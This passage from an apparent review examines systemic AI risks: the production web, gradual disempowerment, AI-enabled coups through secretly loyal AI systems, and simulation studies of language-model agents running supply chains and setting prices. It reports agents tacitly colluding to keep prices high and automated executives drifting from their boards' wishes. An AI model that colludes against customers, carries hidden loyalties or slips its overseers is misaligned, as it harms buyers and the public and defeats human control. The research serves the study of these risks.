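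| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

The production web falls into the first category. Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed most of that damage, but they could not restore a season's drinking water so easily. The case also shows that someone may still be to blame when the cause is diffuse. American authorities later prosecuted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash.

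The first question is who created the technology, which may not be what a public inquiry most needs to know. The three grain firms' shortage would count as diffusion of responsibility if they had bought programs from three vendors, but probably as "worse than expected" if they had all bought from one, even though each firm would have made the same decision to cut its stock.

Critch and Russell recommend rules for the whole group when harms arise from many actors together. They compare this with food safety, where a regulator can test for traces of lead that nobody can taste in one meal but that build up over years. In 2023 they wrote that the United States had no comparably powerful regulator for algorithms.

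### Institutions that need people less

The production web becomes dangerous once its firms can supply themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence well before that, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by machines.

Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions cannot function without human work. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output and labour's share at about 60 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, so firms would have less reason to make what people need.

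States would change in a similar way. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so strong institutions can survive such income, but Norway, unlike a heavily automated state, still needs its citizens' work. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, a check that would weaken if machines replaced them.

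Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. The irrigation district shows how this could happen without hostility. Suppose an automated factory moves in, and it gains $6 from each unit of water and can use all 100 units. The plan with the largest total value gives the factory all the water. Guaranteeing the village 30 units now costs the district $150 instead of $50, although the villagers need no more water than before. If the factory also replaces the villagers' labour and pays most of the district's taxes, the board has less reason to bear that cost.

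Every program in this district could be following its instructions correctly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come downstream, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that such protection can shift the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while directing less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either.

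### When a few people gain control

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also compare AI with oil wealth in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can replace human labour, the companies and governments that control it will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Nobody has to plan this outcome, but the beneficiaries are identifiable and could choose to share the gains. If they foresaw the harm and carried on, their conduct would fit Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference.

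*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a deliberate seizure of power. A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials. If AI becomes capable enough, a head of state or the leader of an AI company might replace these people with AI systems that obey one person, possibly because of loyalties secretly trained into them.

After such a coup, everyone might know who was responsible, but the courts might be too weak to act. In the production web, working courts could still find nobody to charge. The remedies can also conflict. Someone planning a coup would want to seize any authority strong enough to slow every automated firm. Spreading AI among many rival firms makes a coup harder but increases the competition that drives Critch's story. A regulator that could set limits for all firms but not run any of them would reduce this conflict, though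 not remove it.

### Would loyal AI systems prevent the disaster?

In the discussion under Critch's post, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano argued that the disaster depends on programs failing to serve their owners. Shareholders want something from a company, so a program that served them well would not pursue production for its own sake. Christiano asked why a loyal automated chief executive would not tell the board where events were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, loyal programs should work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories.

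Another participant expected governments to step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40 percent of the world's output at the time, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that uncontrolled competition would kill them too. A few governments might then reach an agreement, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war.

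Christiano also doubted that a firm would lose much of its position by caring for people. Christiano estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 percent of their income and one owner reinvested 95 percent, that owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the fall is closer to a third.) Either way, the owner would be thousands of times richer. This is reassuring for goods that an economy can produce in growing quantities, but less so for river water, where a buyer whose share has halved may be outbid for a fixed amount.

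Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree and that boards would knowingly give some of it up. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without consulting it, even after the program warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law may discourage an agreement.

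He added that small imperfections accumulate. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of matching what the owners want, the chance that 10,000 decisions all match is about 37 percent, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and ignores the possibility of correcting them.

Christiano answered that a program that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment, so the solution is to build better programs. Critch agreed that this would help, but thought technology companies would pay for that work anyway, while too few researchers were studying how companies could bargain with one another. He put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures at 10 percent or more this century, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

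Much of this disagreement depends on how much time and labour it takes to supervise an automated company. If a few people can check one in a couple of days, its owners have little to gain by no longer checking. Critch's account becomes more plausible if checking takes months while rivals keep trading.

The objection is also more reassuring for owners than for anyone else. Extinction would kill shareholders, so a program aligned with their interests has a reason to prevent it. But even a program perfectly aligned with the mill's owners could recommend cutting the grain store, because the bakers would bear most of the loss in a local shortage.

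### Resistance and inefficiency

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse its course. Fear of advanced AI could also cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

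The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail, but does not show that it usually would. Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he calls mainly heuristic, have a similar limit. They show that societies can change course, but not that they would do so in time.

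A reviewer who admired Critch's post questioned another of its assumptions, that firms reliably adopt whatever is most efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. This objection matters especially for water and electricity networks, which are often local monopolies. A water company that keeps human engineers does not lose customers to a faster rival, because its pipes are the only ones in the street. Competition is stronger in grain trading and food retail, so Critch's mechanism fits those industries better.

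A coherent scenario can show how a disaster could happen without malice or malfunction, and it can help regulators see where to intervene, but it cannot establish how likely the disaster is. If each of the six steps in the production web had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening would be only 26 percent. Critch's alternative beginnings partly answer this, because an outcome with several possible routes is more likely than any single route. But they all assume that competition outpaces control, so if that assumption is wrong, they all fail. Experiments with AI agents can test individual steps, such as whether automated buyers exhaust a shared stock.

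### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate such risks directly. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030.

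Eighty experts reported expertise in "power centralisation". Their average severity rating was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest, though only 0.05 points separated the top five risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent if governments and organisations added no new safeguards, and at 11 percent if they took "pragmatic" measures, which the study left largely undefined. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert wrote that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means.

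The 95 percent confidence interval around the 18 percent figure runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. It describes uncertainty about the group's average, and individual answers varied much more. If all 80 experts answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points, which is possible only if some gave figures above 50 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and they list power centralisation among the risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate.

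The experts may also have been imagining different events. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy, and the category combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits. One expert justified a high rating by noting that ten companies made up 38 percent of the S&P 500 share index, but that figure measures market value, not who makes decisions. The 18 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely the production web or gradual disempowerment is, and both could take much longer than five years.

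Volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also note that subject experts often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though under much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. The ratings are most useful as evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously and disagree widely about how bad it could become.

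The survey grouped agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing together, and the experts considered this group less vulnerable than sectors such as finance and national security. Several of these industries are central to Critch's story, but the experts were judging only the next few years, when they expected exposure to be greatest where organisations already use AI heavily.

The experts agreed more about who was exposed and who should act. They rated AI users as extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, and for most of the 24 risks they held governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible. That division of responsibility suits a danger that begins with a powerful model better than it suits the grain shortage, because a model's developer would probably have known nothing about the terminal's reserve.

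## Simulations: AI agents running supply chains and computed plans against markets

Researchers can't test Critch's production web on a real economy, but they can put AI agents in charge of a simple simulated supply chain and track orders, stocks and prices. They can also replay the same weeks thirty times, which no company can do with its real supply chain. Other researchers simulate a whole economy to compare a computed plan with a market.

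### The Beer Game

Business schools have used the Beer Game since the 1960s to teach how supply chains go wrong. The players form a chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides only how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Deliveries take about two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low.

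In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Suppose every firm aims to keep two weeks' worth of its current sales in stock. When sales rise from 4 to 8, the retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 8 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 16, and by the same rule it orders 40. The distributor then orders 112, and the factory starts brewing 328. A week later the retailer orders only 8, and the wholesaler orders nothing. This pattern, in which swings in orders grow at each step up the supply chain, is called the bullwhip effect. Human players make it worse by forgetting beer that is already on its way.

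Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced each player with a separate AI agent. They tested language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and the very small Qwen-3 4B, and compared them with 12 cohorts of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Over 30 replications, the best AI configuration cost 80 percent less than the average student team, 652 against 3,207. (The main text says this was Qwen-3 4B, while the appendix lists Qwen2.5 3B.)

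The student average is a weak benchmark because a few teams did very badly. Long and colleagues excluded one team that ran up costs of 208,920. Costs for the other eleven ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735. The best AI configuration's costs were 62 percent lower than the median team's but only 6 percent lower than the best team's. GPT-5 mini without any help ran up costs of 2,142, a third below the student average, but seven of the eleven teams did better.

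### The same game, thirty times

The agents' costs also varied a lot between runs, which the averages don't show. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same customers, prompts and rules. Variation in the table is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
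| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". They measure it by comparing a firm's orders in the same week of many identical games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect is measured across different weeks of one game. In their experiments the retailer's orders barely differed between games, but the factory's differed widely, and the gaps grew as the weeks passed. Orders varied even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the variation must have come from the agents.

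A stylised model shows why small inconsistencies grow. If each agent's decisions carry some random variation with variance σ², the variance of orders at the k-th firm up the line is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of expected orders that a firm wants to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. When θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6, and the factory's minimum is about 28 times the retailer's.

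Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a sound ordering policy, so a vote among their answers mostly repeats the same mistakes. Anyone who wants to approve such a system after a trial run can predict little about the next run from one calm one. A water board could learn a lot from one run of its linear program, because the program gives the same answer every time.

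### What a coordinator adds

Long and colleagues then added a central "orchestrator" with access to information from the whole chain. It shared information but left every decision to the firms, unlike a farm platform that schedules the pumps. When all four agents received the figure for what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 38 percent for GPT-4o mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 18 percent for GPT-5 mini and 7 percent for Qwen-3 4B. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent. The stronger models did worse with the added history and analysis than with the current week's figure alone.

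Firms can therefore get part of the gain from coordination without handing any decisions to a central coordinator. But someone has to choose what information each firm sees, and that choice affects what the firms order, so even a coordinator that only shares information has some power over the result.

The spending cap stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing a huge order, and it lowered costs by 3 to 41 percent, depending on the model. It was the easiest of the tested options to add because it needs no access to the model. However, Long and colleagues capped total spending at twice total customer demand, which a real firm does not know in advance. They acknowledge that too tight a cap could stop a firm from responding to a real shortage.

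Training brought the largest improvement, but only when all four firms used copies of a single model trained on the experience of all of them. Each copy then received only its own firm's figures. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that agents need system-wide cost information. But the shared model's training also scored each decision by the firm's own later costs, so the benefit may come more from pooling experience in one model than from giving the firms a common objective.

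Either way, someone has to collect four firms' records and train the model that all of them will use. Each firm would still place its own orders, but one developer would have influenced all of those orders through the model.

Agents' instructions also affect how steadily they order. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents in a similar game to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks. The cautious agents over-ordered to avoid running out and produced the strongest bullwhip effect, especially at the manufacturer, while the neutral ones kept orders fairly steady. A manager who tells her agent to be cautious could unknowingly destabilise her suppliers.

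### Rules under pressure

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) uses one simulated supply chain to look for failures that no agent intends, rule-breaking under pressure, and collusion. Four agents each run a company for 12 periods. No company may order more than one truckload of 60 units or spend cash it does not have, and the software blocks and records any attempt to do either. The agents can post on a public message board, but the rules forbid side payments and any agreement that hurts customers. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and halts its production for three periods.

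Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, with three sets of customer orders. With all three models, orders varied more than customer demand. Their variance was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then bought in large lots, although the game gave no reward for this. Customers hardly suffered, since every model filled at least 94 percent of their orders in every game, but the companies usually ended with less money than under two simple scripted rules.

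The software blocked only 9 violations of the other rules in 864 decisions, and 8 of them were orders that a company could not afford. Amar's keyword filter detected no proposals for side payments. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents knew that the software recorded violations, and the game gave them no way to transfer money. Amar plans to test agents that believe they are not being monitored.

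Her most useful results concern the method. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed for technical reasons, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. An investigator reading that log would have thought the company had chosen not to buy. Amar now records whether an agent made a decision or its call failed, and operators of real ordering systems would need the same distinction to explain a shortage.

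She also reran Luna's games with the fire, using the same customer orders, and no calls failed in either run. In one game, the supplier's amplification went from 8 in the first run to 134 in the second. With only three sets of orders, a rerun could reverse a conclusion about how the fire affects a particular model.

### A warning that makes things worse

The agents in MANGO Arena learned of the fire when it started. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when agents are warned of a possible disruption. The supply chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update either raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. Any closure lasts from day 17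 to day 19. Each agent is instructed to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

A simple formula gives a sensible response. Average demand is 4 units a day, so the importer would lose 12 units in a three-day closure, and with a 50 percent chance of closure the expected loss is 6. Across 1,000 simulated demand patterns, the best policy of this kind was for the importer alone to add half that amount. It saved only about 1 percent of the chain's cost.

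Joo and colleagues then gave the same warnings to four current models on 10 of those patterns. The table shows how much extra each chain ordered after an update that the storm was approaching, and how the warnings changed the expected cost over all outcomes.

| Who places the orders | Cost with no warning and the port open | Extra units ordered | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, half buffer at the importer | 593 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
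| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The rise was statistically clear for Opus and Sonnet, whose chains paid more on all 10 patterns, but chance could explain the results for Terra and Sol. False alarms accounted for 44 to 90 percent of the losses, but even when the port did close, no AI chain gained on average.

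Sonnet's chain lost much more than its extra orders can explain. Its wholesaler kept buying from the importer before and during the closure, so the importer ran out when it could not restock, and its backlog roughly tripled. The firms in this chain caused the shortage by building their own reserves, whereas the three grain firms had caused a similar one by relying on the same reserve.

Systems other than language models can fail like this too. When all four companies used the formula with its full buffer, the warning raised costs by about 63 on average, because firms downstream pulled stock away from the importer. A coordinator could tell only the importer to stock up. The agents might not have followed that instruction, since their prompts already showed where the port was.

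Unlike Amar's models, all four models kept orders steadier than customer demand in normal weather, so a trial without a typhoon would have shown no bullwhip effect. Joo and colleagues tested one prompt wording and a low level of reasoning, so the models might do better with other settings.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Firms in the Beer Game share a goal, but competing firms may gain by harming their customers. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when algorithms produce such prices without being designed to. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could do this in a simulated market, and in 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues reported the same for GPT-4 agents.

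Those experiments mostly gave every seller the same algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed four cheap models in a four-firm market and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times. The prompt told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a period. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each, so every firm has a strong incentive to undercut.

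In markets where all the agents ran on the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, Gemini agents 72 percent, and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none, but their customers fared worst because prices drifted to an average of 2.62, high enough to hurt the sellers' own profits. Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together captured 92 percent, while a group with one agent of each kind captured 2 percent.

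*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that collusion broke down more easily. Two identical, patient agents set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It rose to 36 percent with three sellers but was only 3 percent with five. Wang and colleagues' suppliers also settled near competitive outcomes, though they played only 10 rounds and chose without seeing each other's decisions. Collusion is therefore a real possibility, but its extent depends on the model, the number of sellers and what they can see.

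The effects of sharing data complicate the case for a central coordinator. Sharing sales figures along a supply chain lowered costs in the Beer Game, but sharing prices among rivals can help them keep prices high. The US Justice Department based its case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, on that theory. A platform that serves both a mill and its competitors could lower their costs and also help them keep prices high.

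Competition law generally requires an agreement, so a court may find that high prices harmed buyers but that no firm broke the law. Lee reports that Gemini tended to hold prices up, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. A rule that punished whoever raised the price would therefore miss the firms that profited most. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn, without an agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

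Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction. But according to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in their market, while outside enforcement did.

### A planner against two markets

Agents in a supply chain cannot settle the calculation debate, because it concerns a whole economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates an economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand and computes what each sector should produce, using the same kind of matrix as Cottrell and Cockshott's plan. In the first market design, firms respond to prices that rise when goods are scarce. The second, a "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger emergency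 supplies.

A separate part of the program gives each system a loss score, where lower is better. The score combines eleven harms, including unmet essential needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, under 25 sets of weights. In the ten main simulated economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.102, against 0.268 for the meta-market and 0.307 for the ordinary market. The planner had the lowest loss in every economy and under every set of weights. It also had the lowest loss in 100 further economies and in a search for conditions where another system would do better.

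Fernández Salguero argues that this does not show planning to be superior, because several design choices favour the planner:

- Only the planner uses the production matrix. Market firms never buy inputs from each other, so the systems do not share the same technology.
- In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or about 41 percent, have no firm, and no firm can enter them. The program assigns 140 firms to sectors at random, which leaves about 59 empty on average.
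- The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner gets a perfect score on that harm whatever it does.
- The score compares the planner's total output with what households want. If a mill grinds 100 tonnes of flour and bakers use 70, only 30 are left to sell as flour, but the program counts all 100.

The 100 extra economies do not resolve these objections, because each has the same bias. The result of a simulated fuel crisis is still informative. The planner left 8 percent of essential needs unmet, compared with 78 percent in the ordinary market and 67 percent in the meta-market. The planner has a rule that raises essential supplies towards 94 percent of demand where capacity allows, and neither market has anything similar. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence for a guaranteed minimum, like the village's 30 units of water. A market with public reserves or rationing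 might do equally well, but Fernández Salguero did not simulate one.

### From toy economies to real ones

Fernández Salguero distinguishes four levels of evidence: whether a program solves its equations correctly, compares its alternatives fairly, matches data from a real economy, and supports a policy that would survive real politics and law. He thinks his benchmark reaches the first level and part of the second. The supply-chain experiments do better on the second, because their agents face the same rules as the students or formulas they compete with. Joo and colleagues also took a step towards the third by basing their port closures on records from 136 ports.

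A toy economy is useful for disproving general claims. One counterexample is enough to show that firms can keep prices high without an agreement, or that a correct warning can raise costs. Researchers can also isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time. But these results don't show how often the same thing happens in real economies, because real firms have contracts, can call each other, and have managers who notice a strange order.

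Lee cites a study of field data from German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the laboratory finding that collusion depends on how rival programs interact, though the stations' software was not a language model. No comparable study yet exists for AI agents that order food or fuel.

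The simulations also leave out most of what accountability involves. The researchers set every objective, and the customers could not object to a shortage or demand an explanation. Testing whether people would accept an automated allocation requires experiments with people, such as those in which participants vote on sharing rules that an AI designed.

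## Experiments and surveys: what people accept from an automated allocator

Customers in those simulated supply chains could not complain about delays. Other researchers have applied an automated sharing rule to people, paid them according to what it gave them, and asked what they thought of it. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a rule as acceptable, but not whether it deserves acceptance, because a majority may like an allocation that wrongs a few people or resent a fair one that costs it money.

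### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system at DeepMind to design a rule that people would vote for as a way to divide money. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a score, in this case the number of votes.

Groups of four people from the UK and the US played an online game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player privately put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a referee then divided it. Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she puts in, so each player earns most by leaving the others to contribute, as a farmer might leave her neighbours to repair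 a shared canal.

The experiment tested the AI's rule against three others based on theories of justice. To see how they differ, suppose the player with 10 coins puts in 5, while the other three have 4 each and put in all of them. The 17 coins grow to 27.2.

| Rival rule | Richer player gets back | Each other player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% of 776 |
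| Libertarian: 1.6 times what each put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian: by the fraction of their coins each put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% of 1,744 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back, so she would have done better to keep them. In earlier games with 756 players, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they put in, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of them.

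More than 3,200 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, but the result depended on how unequal the players were. When all four players had 10 coins, the AI's rule took 64.5 percent of the vote. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it lost with 43.5 percent, according to Koster and colleagues' preprint. The preprint's breakdown adds up to 1,768 votes against this rival, which would make the overall share 53.8 percent. The published text pools the two most unequal conditions and reports 47.4 percent, which is not reliably different from half.

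Koster and colleagues also trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When players had unequal numbers of coins, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. Of 736 players, 57.2 percent preferred the first AI's rule.

Koster and colleagues also tested the AI against human referees, 61 former players whom they trained for up to an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the poorer players had 4 coins, the AI won 63.3 percent of the votes. The human referees were more reluctant than the AI to withhold money from the richer player, and gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. However, the referees had practised on three games, while the AI had trained on millions of simulated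 ones.

Players saw the two referees labelled only "A" and "B", so their votes measure whether they liked how a rule treated them. The votes are weak evidence of whether players would accept a decision they knew a machine had made.

### Who chose majority approval

Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes relieves researchers, who may not be representative, of the burden of choosing an objective for everybody else. But somebody had to choose votes as the objective, and the researchers did. They also chose the game and the rival rules. No person voted during the training itself, so they wrote a formula for how simulated players would vote:

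probability of voting for rule A = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4d))

Here d is how much more the player received from the fund under A than under B over the whole game, divided by her coins per round. If A paid her one round's worth of coins more than B, she would vote for A about 80 percent of the time. So winning votes in training meant paying enough players well relative to what they started with.

The formula was a reasonable guess about how real people would vote. In a questionnaire after the vote, players' belief that a rule would pay them more was by far the strongest predictor of their choice, although beliefs about fairness and cooperation also mattered. The prospect of a favourable outcome thus explains much of the approval. A player who received nothing could not ask the referee why or appeal.

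Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling such a method democratic. They describe it as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organised groups and public argument. People may change their minds when they deliberate, and a program that adds up existing preferences does not allow for this. The players could choose between two rules, but could not propose a third or argue about what the fund was for.

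Koster and colleagues answer part of this objection. They present their method as a way to discover policies, and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them. They also acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority. Their game reduces this danger because the poorer players always outnumber the richer one. In the irrigation district, the farms might have more votes than the village, and a program trained to win votes could learn to leave the village without water. Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups, as laws protect minorities. The village's guaranteed 30 units would be one such constraint, but designers would have to add it because nothing in training a program to win votes would lead the program to do so.

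### Keeping a shared stock alive

Some of the same researchers later trained an AI manager to maximise the total that players took home from a stock that could run out, rather than to win votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*).

The stock was a field of up to 200 flowers. Each round, the manager offered flowers to four players, who could keep them as earnings or return some to the field. Returned flowers grew by 40 percent, but a field that reached zero never recovered. If the manager handed out all 200 and the players returned 143, the field would be full again, and they could share the other 57 every round. If they kept all 200, there would be nothing to share in later rounds.

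In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each of four managers. Equal offers let players return little and rely on what others returned, and only 5 percent of those groups still had flowers after 40 rounds. Offers proportional to each player's last return kept 60 percent of groups going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards and could not return anything again. An even mixture of the two methods kept 30 percent of groups going.

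Under the AI manager, 65 percent of groups lasted, and in more than half of those all four players were still taking part. Total earnings were about two and a half times those under the proportional manager. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The AI shared flowers more equally when they were plentiful. When they were scarce, it cut off players who had returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then drew them back with a generous offer.

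Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional offers, and the weight on equal offers is

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the number of flowers in the field. With 200 flowers everyone gets the same. With 190 the weight on equal offers is already down to about a third, and with 180 it is a tenth. In the second experiment this rule produced about as much as the AI and shared it more equally. A retrained AI later earned somewhat more in total, again with more inequality.

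The ratings clearly favored the simple rule, which players found fairer and easier to understand and were more willing to play under again. But the comparison was uneven, so it is weak evidence that people value an explanation more than a larger total. Koster and colleagues told the simple rule's groups how its offers would change with the size of the field. They deliberately told the AI's groups only that the manager aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the manager it had played with, so nobody chose between the two.

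An agency that has to justify its allocations could still use this result. It could have an AI search for a good rule, then adopt a version short enough to print on one page, which would have lost little in this game. A real canal differs from the game in important ways, though. Unlike Ostrom's irrigators, the players could not talk, punish one another or change the rules. They also all drew on one field, whereas *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of many small pools that overlap between neighbours.

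### A food charity's own rule

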